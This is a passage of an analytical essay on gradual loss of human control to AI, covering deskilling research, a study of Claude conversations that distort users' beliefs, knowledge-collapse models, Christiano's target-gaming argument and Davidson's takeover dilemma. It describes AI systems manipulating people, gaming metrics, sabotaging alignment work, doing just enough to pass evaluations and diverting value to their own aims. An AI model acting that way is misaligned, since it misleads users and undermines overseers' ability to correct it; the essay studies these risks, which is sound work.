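Krook considers the objection that handing over decisions can be good. One comparison of insurance claims found that Waymo's driverless cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers, and 92% fewer for injuries. Krook replies that a car built to prevent all harm might refuse to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night. But people can give up steering without giving up the choice of where to go. Krook's reply works only if giving up steering leads to giving up that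 choice, or if any loss of autonomy outweighs the added safety. Krook assumed the latter from the start.

### Losing a skill, never learning it and not using it

People can come to depend on AI in three ways that are easy to confuse. An experienced loan officer who stops judging applications may get worse at it, which is called deskilling. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never become good at the job, which medical education researchers call "never-skilling", according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. Or an officer may still be able to judge a loan but accept the system's answer because disagreeing takes time.

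These three problems call for different remedies. A deskilled officer needs practice, and a trainee needs a period of learning without AI. An officer who defers out of habit needs a reason to disagree, such as a manager who doesn't punish them for it. Deference is the easiest to reverse, but it can lead to the other two if it lasts.

### Experienced doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

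At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

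The comparison was not randomised, and the patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, suspects that other differences between the groups remain. Budzyń and colleagues also did not report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

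Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. A change of habit might explain the drop better. Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking growths for them. Doctors who are used to the markers may search less thoroughly on days without them. If so, they might recover quickly once they knew about the problem.

Other evidence is thin and partly conflicting. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A published letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy…* (2026), contrasts the Polish study with a Japanese one by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI kept improving over three years, particularly among the best doctors. But the letter also notes that doctors in the Japanese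 study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that the markers may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

Patients may still be better off while their doctors are using AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 American colonoscopies, which found that AI raised detection among doctors of every skill level. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may overstate AI's benefit, because the doctors working without it may have already become worse through using it on other days. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without examining the design of each trial.

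### Learning with AI

Never-skilling is easier to study experimentally, because researchers can choose a skill that none of the participants have yet. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

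The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to The Next Web. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them themselves.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

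| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

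The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. This suggests that using AI doesn't have to prevent learning. But the participants chose how to use it, so those who asked questions may already have been more curious or able. The groups were also very small.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial can't show what anyone would remember months later. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents that do the work without needing detailed questions. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the company had no commercial reason to want this result.

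Keeping people from using AI was difficult. In an early pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The next pilot gave stricter warnings, and about 25% still used it. An employer who tells trainees to learn without AI could have the same trouble.

Shen and Tamkin also cite two earlier studies of other kinds of work. Wu and colleagues found that AI improved people's work on tasks such as writing a Facebook post, but the improvement disappeared when they moved on to other tasks without it. Wiles and colleagues found that AI helped consultants without technical training do data science, but they lost the added ability when they no longer had the AI. In both cases people failed to gain a lasting skill rather than losing one they already had.

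*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across controlled experiments on learning. AI help repeatedly improves people's work on the task at hand, but what they can later do alone stays the same or gets worse. The outcome varies a lot with how the interaction is designed, so learning with AI doesn't have to make people less capable.

It is still unclear what is happening outside experiments. According to the same paper, controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, and AI companies' usage data, which covers millions of people, doesn't show what they learn. An employer may therefore see excellent work from its junior staff for years without finding out whether they could do any of it without AI.

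### People who let AI decide

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied something closer to deference in *Who's in Charge?*. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask AI to write a letter to the council and send it without noticing that the letter takes a different position from theirs.

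Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort a person's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, a conservative figure for a large chatbot according to the study, that would be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

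Most of these figures describe a potential for harm. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to tell the chatbot.

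The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not explain the rise, which may reflect new models, growing trust in AI, or a change in who was leaving ratings. Users also gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its AI to please people might make the problem worse.

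The study covers only one company's product. It looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over time. It also doesn't measure skill. The study says that a person can lose a skill without losing power, and gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

### Could a whole society forget what it knows?

The evidence so far concerns individuals. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model mathematically what might happen to a society's knowledge as a whole. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as how much risk one investor can bear. Good decisions need both, and each makes the other more useful.

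People who work through a decision usually learn about their own situation and about the subject at the same time. An investor who studies the options, for example, learns about their own needs and about finance, and some of what they learn about finance reaches other people. If an AI agent can recommend a portfolio, the investor has less reason to study. Their decisions improve, but they add less to shared knowledge. Individuals have no reason to consider that loss, because it falls almost entirely on others.

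If people cut back their effort sharply enough and the AI is accurate enough, the model ends in "knowledge collapse", in which general knowledge disappears. Below that level of accuracy, there can be two stable outcomes, and a society avoids collapse only if it starts with enough knowledge. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, even though each person is right to use it.

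Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to a short formula. If *G* is the stock of general knowledge and *e* is people's average effort, next year's stock is

(1 − *δ*)*G* + *λe*,

where *δ* is the share of knowledge lost each year and *λ* is how much a unit of effort adds.

Suppose that *δ* and *λ* are both 0.1, and that people put in more effort when there is more knowledge to build on, so that *e* = *bG*. The stock of knowledge is then multiplied by 0.9 + 0.1*b* every year. If *b* is 1, the stock stays the same. If AI reduces *b* to 0.5, the stock shrinks by 5% a year, halves in about 14 years and keeps falling towards zero. If professional rules instead keep effort fixed at 0.4, the stock settles at 0.4, where it loses and gains 0.04 a year.

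The outcome therefore depends on how much people reduce their effort, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that the paper presenting the model does not estimate this. The most relevant evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. That fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats, or used the time they saved to work on harder problems.

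Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. In real life, older people who learned without AI live alongside younger people and can teach them. Their teaching should at least slow a collapse, though it helps less once the older people have also grown up with AI.

According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, the model implies that a government should first impose a temporary moratorium on AI agents so that public knowledge can recover, and then permanently cap their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. They would rather improve how people pool and check what they know, which always helps in the model too.

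Acemoglu and colleagues also question the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. In a version of the model where AI can partly replace human learning, knowledge shrinks without disappearing. This version still raises a concern about human control. In the original model, people would eventually notice that decisions were getting worse, but if AI could keep discovering what it needed, its decisions might stay excellent while people understood them less and less.

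### When the formula is better

The skill-erosion account can make human judgement sound better than it was. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical formulas at predicting, for example, who would succeed in training or break parole. In nearly all of them, the formulas did at least as well as the experts. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly better in a third to almost half of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%.

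At the invented bank, too, most of the officers' overrides turned out to be wrong. A bank that lets its officers keep deciding, to preserve a skill that was never very good, may refuse loans to people who would have repaid them.

Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula, such as when it predicts that someone will go to the cinema on Friday but that person has just broken a leg. However, experts tend to see exceptions too often. A bank might therefore want its officers to recognise rare cases, such as a flood that has closed every business in a town, and leave ordinary applications to the system.

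The worry about control remains despite this research. The formulas predicted outcomes that people had already chosen, and a bank can't use an accuracy score to decide whether it should care about anything besides repayment. Meehl's formulas were also simple enough for a clerk to work through on paper, so the people relying on them could still see how they produced an answer and change them. By the tenth year of the bank's system, its staff can no longer do this.

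### From lost skill to lost power

Even if AI erodes skills, it isn't obvious that people would lose power as a result. History gives some support to Krueger's doubts on this point, since societies have given up many skills without harm. Few people in rich countries can now shoe a horse or make their own clothes, and this has not made them less able to govern themselves.

Losing skills could lead to losing control if people who can't do a task can't check it either. Shen and Tamkin's result on finding errors supports this, since supervising AI requires that skill. But people often check work they couldn't do themselves. A diner can judge a meal without being able to cook. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications can count how many borrowers default, submit invented applications to see how the system treats them, or use a second AI system to examine the first.

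Such checks work well when results arrive quickly and everyone agrees on what a good result is. They work badly for a 30-year mortgage, or when both AI systems have the same fault. And as Bainbridge saw, even people who keep all their skills can't follow a machine that decides faster and weighs more factors than anyone could, so they would still lose the ability to check its work directly.

Skill erosion may also leave people unable to go back to doing the work themselves. Suppose a bank with 200 loan officers stops hiring and loses a fifth of those remaining each year. After ten years it has about 21 left. If each can train two newcomers every three years, and the newcomers can then train others, the bank has 189 officers after six years of training. If it waits 20 years, it has two officers left, and the same process takes 12 years to produce 162. If it waits until the last one has gone,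 new officers have to learn from books or from teachers elsewhere.

People have sometimes recovered a skill in time. The US Naval Academy dropped navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt GPS. The Next Web reports that Ford has been rehiring engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong. Both could still find people who had the skills. AI might also help people relearn skills they had handed over to it, but they would then depend on it to teach them correctly.

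Skill erosion matters mainly because it makes other losses of control harder to reverse, even if it wouldn't disempower anyone by itself. A society that still has skilled people can recover from a loss of control that began for some other reason, such as competition between banks. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, lost skill lowers *Q*, the probability that people keep or regain their influence.

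Lost skill could also weaken people's bargaining power. On the institutional account, workers lose leverage over an employer that no longer needs them even if they remain skilled. Skill matters more in bargaining with whoever supplies the AI. Suppose a bank pays $5 million a year for its system and could do the same work by hand for $20 million. The supplier can't charge much more than $20 million, because the bank would go back to using people. If nobody can still do the work by hand and there is no other supplier, the bank has to accept almost any price that wouldn't force it to close, and almost any change to how the system works.

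### A bank with nobody left to train

In the bank's fourth year, its officers could still judge a loan but increasingly accepted the system's answer. By the tenth, many of them had left or lost the skill, and the newest staff had never decided a case alone. On the skill-erosion account, the most important moment may have been when the bank stopped hiring trainees, between those two years. Nobody would have noticed a problem then, because the experienced officers were still there and their reviews were as good as ever.

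The bank could have kept some of that skill by making officers decide a sample of applications before they saw the system's answer. Suppose it receives 100,000 applications a year and each takes an officer an hour. If 20 officers each spent 500 hours a year on this practice, a quarter of their working time, they would decide 10,000 applications, a tenth of the total. New officers could start without AI, then learn when to doubt its answers, and only later use it under supervision. The Next Web reports that a group of medical researchers recommends this sequence for trainee doctors.

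The bank could still follow the system's answer in every case, so that no borrower suffered from an officer's mistake. But officers who know their answers never count may stop trying, and they would never find out whether applicants they wanted to accept but the system rejected would have repaid. To keep officers who could take over, the bank would probably have to let some of their decisions stand and accept a few more bad loans.

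## Accounts that begin with present harms, metrics and markets

A bank board that judges its lending by the default rate would probably refuse to accept a few more bad loans to keep its loan officers in practice. Companies, schools and governments made the same mistake of relying on numbers that left out much of what mattered long before they could delegate decisions to AI.

Some writers think that people began losing control before AI arrived, and that AI speeds up the loss. Some of them blame measurement, while others blame capitalism or a shared cause behind many modern crises. Still others expect the everyday harms of AI to accumulate until society breaks down. If the process is old and people have lived with it so far, all these writers need to explain what AI changes.

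### Getting what you measure

The argument in "You get what you measure", one part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, does not depend on AI systems seeking influence. In Christiano's example, someone who wants a voter named Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him, see which ones work, and reuse those. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote has to understand what they are doing, because no quick result shows which help was good and so they can't learn by trial and error. Machine learning mostly works by trying many things and doing more of what succeeds, so it helps the persuader much more than the adviser.

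Organisations already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects AI to make this much worse. A company seeking profit may start by giving customers something they value, but eventually it makes more money by manipulating them and capturing its regulators. For a while, people notice such problems and respond with better measures or new rules. As the economy gets more complex, they need AI for this work too, and that AI also learns by trial and error to hit a measurable target. In the end, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large reform. People may never agree that things have gone wrong, because for a while they really will be getting richer.

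The default rate could displace the bank's goal in the same way. Suppose the board wants to lend to people in its region who can make good use of a loan. It can't measure that, so it tells the system to keep the default rate low, which usually means avoiding bad loans. A thousand people apply. Of the 600 with long credit histories, 2% would default, and of the 400 with short ones, 6% would.

| What the system does | Borrowers | Defaults this year | Default rate |
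|---|---|---|---|
| Lends to everyone | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |
| Refuses people with short credit histories | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Also lends some struggling borrowers enough to cover their missed payments | 600 | 6 | 1% |

Refusing everyone with a short history prevents 24 defaults but also turns away 376 people who would have repaid. Those people don't affect the default rate because the bank never lends to them. The system then gives new loans to six of the twelve struggling borrowers, which keeps them from defaulting this year, but they now owe more and may default later. The default rate has fallen by almost three-quarters, but the bank is less useful to its region than before.

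If the board notices, it can add a target of 400 loans a year to people with short histories, which the system can meet with loans of $50. The board can forbid such small loans too. But each correction depends on somebody remembering what the lending was for and seeing what the system is doing.

The bank would probably not go quite this far if it wanted to make a profit, since most of the people it refused would have paid interest. But profit is also a measure, and it reflects what borrowers pay rather than whether the loan left them better off.

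*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* restates Christiano's argument as requiring the gap between easy and hard goals to be much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions, and doubts that the outcome is likely enough to worry about. Tobias Baumann, commenting on *What failure looks like*, pointed out that people already chase what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness but thought it was the most likely way for things to go wrong.

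Baumann's objection is stronger now than it was in 2019, because language models can follow loosely worded instructions and discuss what a borrower needs. But a company still has to choose which models to keep, and it often chooses by a score. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to undo this kind of damage, such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks, but they would do so only if they still wanted to.

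### When people adopt the measure as their goal

In Christiano's story, people lose the ability to get what they want, while *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how their wants can change.

The philosopher Nguyen describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore step-counting Fitbits. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily targets. Nguyen suspects they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

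Nguyen defines value capture as a process that begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still developing. They encounter a simplified version of those values, often a number, in their surroundings. It comes to dominate their decisions even though they haven't adapted it to their own circumstances. They may have welcomed the simplified version, as people do when they buy a Fitbit to make themselves walk more.

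American law schools are Nguyen's main example. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking them, some schools specialised in research, some in corporate law and some in serving poor communities, so applicants had to think about what they wanted. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that most applicants came to want the highest-ranked school they could get into. Most schools gave up missions that the ranking formula did not count, because schools that kept them fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants.

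The schools may have changed only because they had to, but governments have worked to climb the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, even though a higher rank brought no concrete reward. The UN published the index with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, but governments largely ignored the report.

Using a number does not have to lead to value capture. Someone can count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel healthier, and stop if they don't. Nguyen contrasts this with "application capture", in which people still describe their values as they always did but judge each case by the number. The bank's directors might sincerely say that the bank exists to serve its region, and then judge the year a good one because defaults fell.

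Shulman's well-aligned AI could offer to undo the damage, but directors like these would be hard to help because they would not see any. Human control includes the ability to set goals, and people who adopt whatever goal is easiest to measure have given up part of that ability, even if every AI system obeys them.

Nguyen thinks simple values have a competitive advantage, both in people's own reasoning and when people have to justify themselves to others. For example, a director who wants to lend to people with short credit histories has to defend a complicated judgement, while a colleague who opposes the loans only has to point to the default rate.

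People can stop letting metrics guide them. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, Nguyen absorbed philosophy's rankings without anyone recommending them. After ten years he was so bored that he nearly quit the profession, but he abandoned the metrics and followed his curiosity instead. A bank would find this harder than an academic, because its shareholders and regulators would still ask for the metrics.

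David Krueger traces the same problem to information technology, which rewards whatever organisations can standardise and count. A call centre that makes its staff follow a script provides cheap, reliable service that it can repeat anywhere, partly because the staff can no longer make their own decisions. Technology also makes large influence campaigns possible, so money buys political power, which can bring in more money.

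Krueger worried about gradual loss of control before hearing about deep learning in 2012, and thinks it can happen "even with stupid AI". More capable AI could judge a caller's case on its merits instead of reading from a script, but Krueger points out that this would also tempt managers to put it in charge of more.

### Capitalism and the "meta-crisis"

Critics of capitalism argue that owners choose what companies measure, and that they choose profit. On this view, companies in a market already treat people as disposable, and AI lets them go further. If so, designing better measures may not be enough, because an owner has little reason to adopt one that costs money. One remedy would be to change who owns companies and what companies are for.

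Krueger considers this a decent rough version of the concern but does not fully endorse it. Governments are a danger as well as companies, because they too could turn against citizens they no longer need, and "communist" states have killed their own people by the millions. Krueger is also often unsure what critics of capitalism object to, and wonders what alternative they have in mind.

The vagueness matters because different meanings of "capitalism" call for different remedies. If it means investor ownership, the remedy could be to transfer the bank to its borrowers. If it means competition, the remedy would be a rule that binds all banks, since a borrower-owned bank would still lose business to faster rivals. If it means the pursuit of profit, the government could run the bank without a profit target, but its managers might still refuse loans to people with short credit histories to keep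 the default rate down.

The "meta-crisis" is a broader version of the same idea. *Metacrisis*, an overview of the concept, names Daniel Schmachtenberger as probably its best-known proponent. He holds that ecological destruction, nuclear war and threats from AI share structural causes, or "generator functions". These include perverse economic incentives and coordination failures called "multipolar traps".

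On the podcast The Great Simplification (2022), Schmachtenberger proposed looking for common causes of species loss, war and supply-chain failures instead of treating them as separate problems. In a later episode (2024), he argued that people often reach a narrow goal by pushing harm elsewhere and then call the result progress. This judgement suffers from survivorship bias, because the people making it are those who benefited, not the cultures and species that disappeared.

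A passage in How to Save the World's *What Might Have Been* describes AI as accelerating all the other risks in this theory, rather than as one more risk among them. The theory's most useful contribution may be its warning about remedies that only move a problem. If a country limits automated lending, for example, its banks may continue it through subsidiaries abroad.

Perverse incentives and multipolar traps are different mechanisms. A multipolar trap requires several parties, but a bank with no competitors can still reward its staff for the wrong thing. Someone who blames both has named two causes without showing what they share. Krueger's summary, that people make collective decisions badly, is probably true, but it was also true of the Romans and the Maya, so it can't by itself explain why the danger is greater now.

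Schmachtenberger replies that earlier civilisations could ruin their own surroundings, but a global one can damage the whole biosphere and has weapons of mass destruction. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Schmachtenberger says that the change in magnitude has become a change in kind. This is a good reason to think that the same bad decisions now do more harm, but it doesn't identify which cause to remove, or how.

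People have also solved some global problems without addressing any deeper cause. The treaty to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer dates from 1987, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Governments signed it during the Cold War and without reforming capitalism. But refrigerators could use other chemicals, and AI that outperforms people may be much harder to replace.

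### Everyday harms that end in collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) starts from harms usually discussed under AI ethics, such as disinformation and biased decisions. Many writers on extinction treat these harms separately from what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risks, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. Kasirzadeh proposes that there are also accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions reinforce one another and weaken a society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

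Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario that takes place in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. Five kinds of harm have built up:

1. Manipulation: forged videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and each successful deception makes people easier to deceive again.
2. Insecurity: criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories design pathogens with AI, and people can't tell whether a message from a friend is genuine.
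3. Surveillance and loss of trust: democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves in case someone is watching.
4. Economic disruption: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-centred bloc.
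5. Rights violations: governments and companies collect personal data constantly, and AI systems single out some people for unfair treatment.

An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order together. AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

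If each of the five harms removes a fifth of a society's remaining capacity to absorb shocks, about 33% of the original capacity is left (0.8^5). A shock that would have used up half of the original capacity would then exceed what is left.

The scenario illustrates this poorly, though. According to the hypothesis, a modest shock should be enough, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To show that the earlier harms made the difference, Kasirzadeh would have to compare the society of 2040 with one that suffered the same attack without those harms.

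The claim that society could not recover also needs more support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but it doesn't show that societies can't recover from one. The flash crash of 2010 has the same limitation, because share prices rebounded within half an hour. The philosopher Petr Jedlička adds in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh models only feedback that makes the risks worse.

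In most accounts of gradual disempowerment, the economy grows and AI systems work well, but people have little say in what those systems do. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI systems fail along with everything else, and nobody is in control.

Measures that prevent collapse may therefore do little about an orderly loss of influence. Backup generators and spare computers that would keep the bank running through a blackout wouldn't help a family it refuses on an ordinary day. An automated economy that withstood every shock might need people less. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data about harms that add up, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. To detect an orderly loss of influence, those bodies would also have to check whether people could still change what a well-functioning system does.

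The two outcomes can make each other more likely. If the bank's computers failed in its tenth year, no officer could take over the lending, so people's earlier loss of control would make the breakdown worse.

### What AI changes

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on *What failure looks like*, asked whether Christiano was predicting a catastrophe or describing current events. Mowshowitz thought that problems with measurement were already quite bad before machine learning. Krueger similarly says that one could see gradual disempowerment in advertising, corporate media and money in politics, which makes it unclear how far back to start. A magazine's ranking led law schools to give up their separate missions, and AI was not involved.

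AI could simply make such processes faster. The total harm from a bad target depends on how much harm it does each year and how long people take to correct it, so acceleration increases the total only if correction does not keep up. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 400 people a year and takes three years to notice and fix the problem, for a total of 1,200 people. If AI lets the bank handle ten times as many applications a year and the correction still takes three years, the total is 12,000. If AI also helps the bank correct the mistake ten times faster, the total is 1,200 again.

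People have not lost control for good as long as the corrections still come. AI would make the process different in kind if it removed whatever used to end it. A loan officer who saw that a target was producing absurd refusals could make an exception or complain, but a bank without loan officers has nobody to do that. A company that treated its workers as disposable still needed workers, and AI could remove that limit too. These accounts therefore need a step from the institutional account or the skill-erosion account to explain how an old harm becomes a permanent loss of control.

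Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to supply such a step for governments. Sahoo argues that AI systems competing for attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow dangers. Governments then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation seems slow. Eventually too few people are left who could plan ahead or challenge the AI's recommendations. This part of the argument is plausible, and it supports Krueger's point that the problem would remain even without the profit motive.

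Sahoo also claims that the loss becomes irreversible, usually within 15 to 20 years, but the mathematical model assumes much of that result. Each year it multiplies human capacity by

1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09,

where *D* is the share of decisions that the government delegates and the 0.09 applies only when the capacity goes unused. If the government delegates everything, capacity shrinks by 17% a year and halves in less than four years. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never grow. If training restored 5% of the original capacity every year, the decline would stop at 0.05 / 0.17, or about 29%, and a larger programme would preserve more.

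The historical evidence is no stronger. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and says the 2007 figure was about 86% of all federal spending. But the government spent more than $2.5 trillion in 2007, so the share would be 6% at most. The decline in spending would also have begun long before governments could delegate much to AI.

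A regulator could find out whether AI was accelerating an old problem or changing its nature by comparing banks that have the same target but use different amounts of AI. It would need to know how many rejected applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere, and whether borrowers ended up deeper in debt. AI would be accelerating the old problem if the default rate became a worse guide to these outcomes as banks used more AI, but all the banks improved once the regulator changed the target. If the new target worked at banks that still had loan officers but failed at banks that had none, however often the regulator revised it, AI would have changed the problem's nature by removing something that used to correct it.

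Kasirzadeh's hypothesis needs a different test, because it concerns recovery from shocks. Researchers could record how long payment systems, hospitals and power grids take to recover from failures of similar size. If recovery took longer each year as AI spread, and took longest where several of the five harms were worst, that would be evidence that weakness was building up before any collapse.

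## Whether gradual loss of control differs from takeover and concentrated power

Suppose the regulator finds that AI has removed whatever used to correct the banks' mistakes. This looks like an early stage of AI takeover if the AI systems are quietly pursuing their own aims, and like power concentration if the banks' owners are getting richer and harder to challenge.

Kulveit and colleagues contrasted gradual disempowerment with abrupt takeover. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave some people in power. He regards the idea as a useful way to think about those two risks, but not as an important risk of its own.

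### Davidson's dilemma

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will be badly misaligned, well aligned or somewhere in between.
2. If they are badly misaligned, they will seek power, and the danger is AI takeover.
3. If they are well aligned, the people who control them will keep their power. Everyone else may lose theirs, but that is power concentration.
4. If they are in between, so that they neither seek power nor fully serve people, this condition probably won't last.

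Davidson supports the third premise partly by objecting that people would still receive the income from capital and that a few leaders who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate.

Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The guess comes from notes that Davidson calls very rough, written after a couple of days with the paper. One of the paper's authors replied that a risk can be worth considering even if it is less likely than the worst alternatives, and Davidson accepted that the comparison needed qualifying.

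Davidson also accepts that power can become concentrated in two very different ways. A small group can seize it, or an elite can let markets and cultural change gradually take it from everyone else. Inspecting the bank's system for secret instructions might stop a coup, but it would not help borrowers who lose influence because nobody needs them. So whether gradual disempowerment counts as a separate risk depends partly on whether one sorts risks by outcome or by cause. Duvenaud allows that it may be a subset or an extension of the alignment problem, but thinks working on it may take different skills.

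### Why partial alignment might not last

Gradual disempowerment would be most distinct from takeover and concentrated power in the in-between case, where the bank's system might do well at everything the bank can check and slightly badly at everything else, without any plan to gain power. Davidson doubts that this would last, because people could set millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. Gradual disempowerment would take years, and each system could do a century of thinking every year.

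Davidson expects that if the systems are aligned well enough to make some progress, they will help build better-aligned successors, which will make more progress. If they aren't, he expects the work to stall, possibly because the systems are sabotaging it, in which case the danger is again power-seeking AI.

Suppose 16% of an AI system's decisions go against what its users want, and each generation of AI helps build the next. The error rate falls to 0.5% after five generations if each one halves it, but reaches 81% after four if each one increases it by half. It stays near 16% only if improvement and deterioration almost cancel out.

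Davidson admits that the in-between condition might last anyway. AI systems might do just enough alignment work to earn a good score, without trying to solve the problem or to stop others from solving it. Working out what people would want on reflection may also get harder as AI systems become more intelligent and do more complicated things.

The argument also assumes that people will use a solution once they have one. The co-author who questioned Davidson's comparison expects large trade-offs between safety and performance, and expects competition to keep companies from adopting the aligned system even when it exists. The bank might know how to get the error down to 0.5% but leave it at 16% because the better system is slower. Faster alignment research would not help unless it also reduced these trade-offs. As Davidson says, the problem is still misaligned AI, but a remedy would have to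 address competition too.

### A world that stops asking for the truth

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the opposing view. In one version, which depends on misalignment, customers come to prefer AI systems that are not fully honest. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent systems that divert more than 99% of the value to their own aims and leave their owners the rest.

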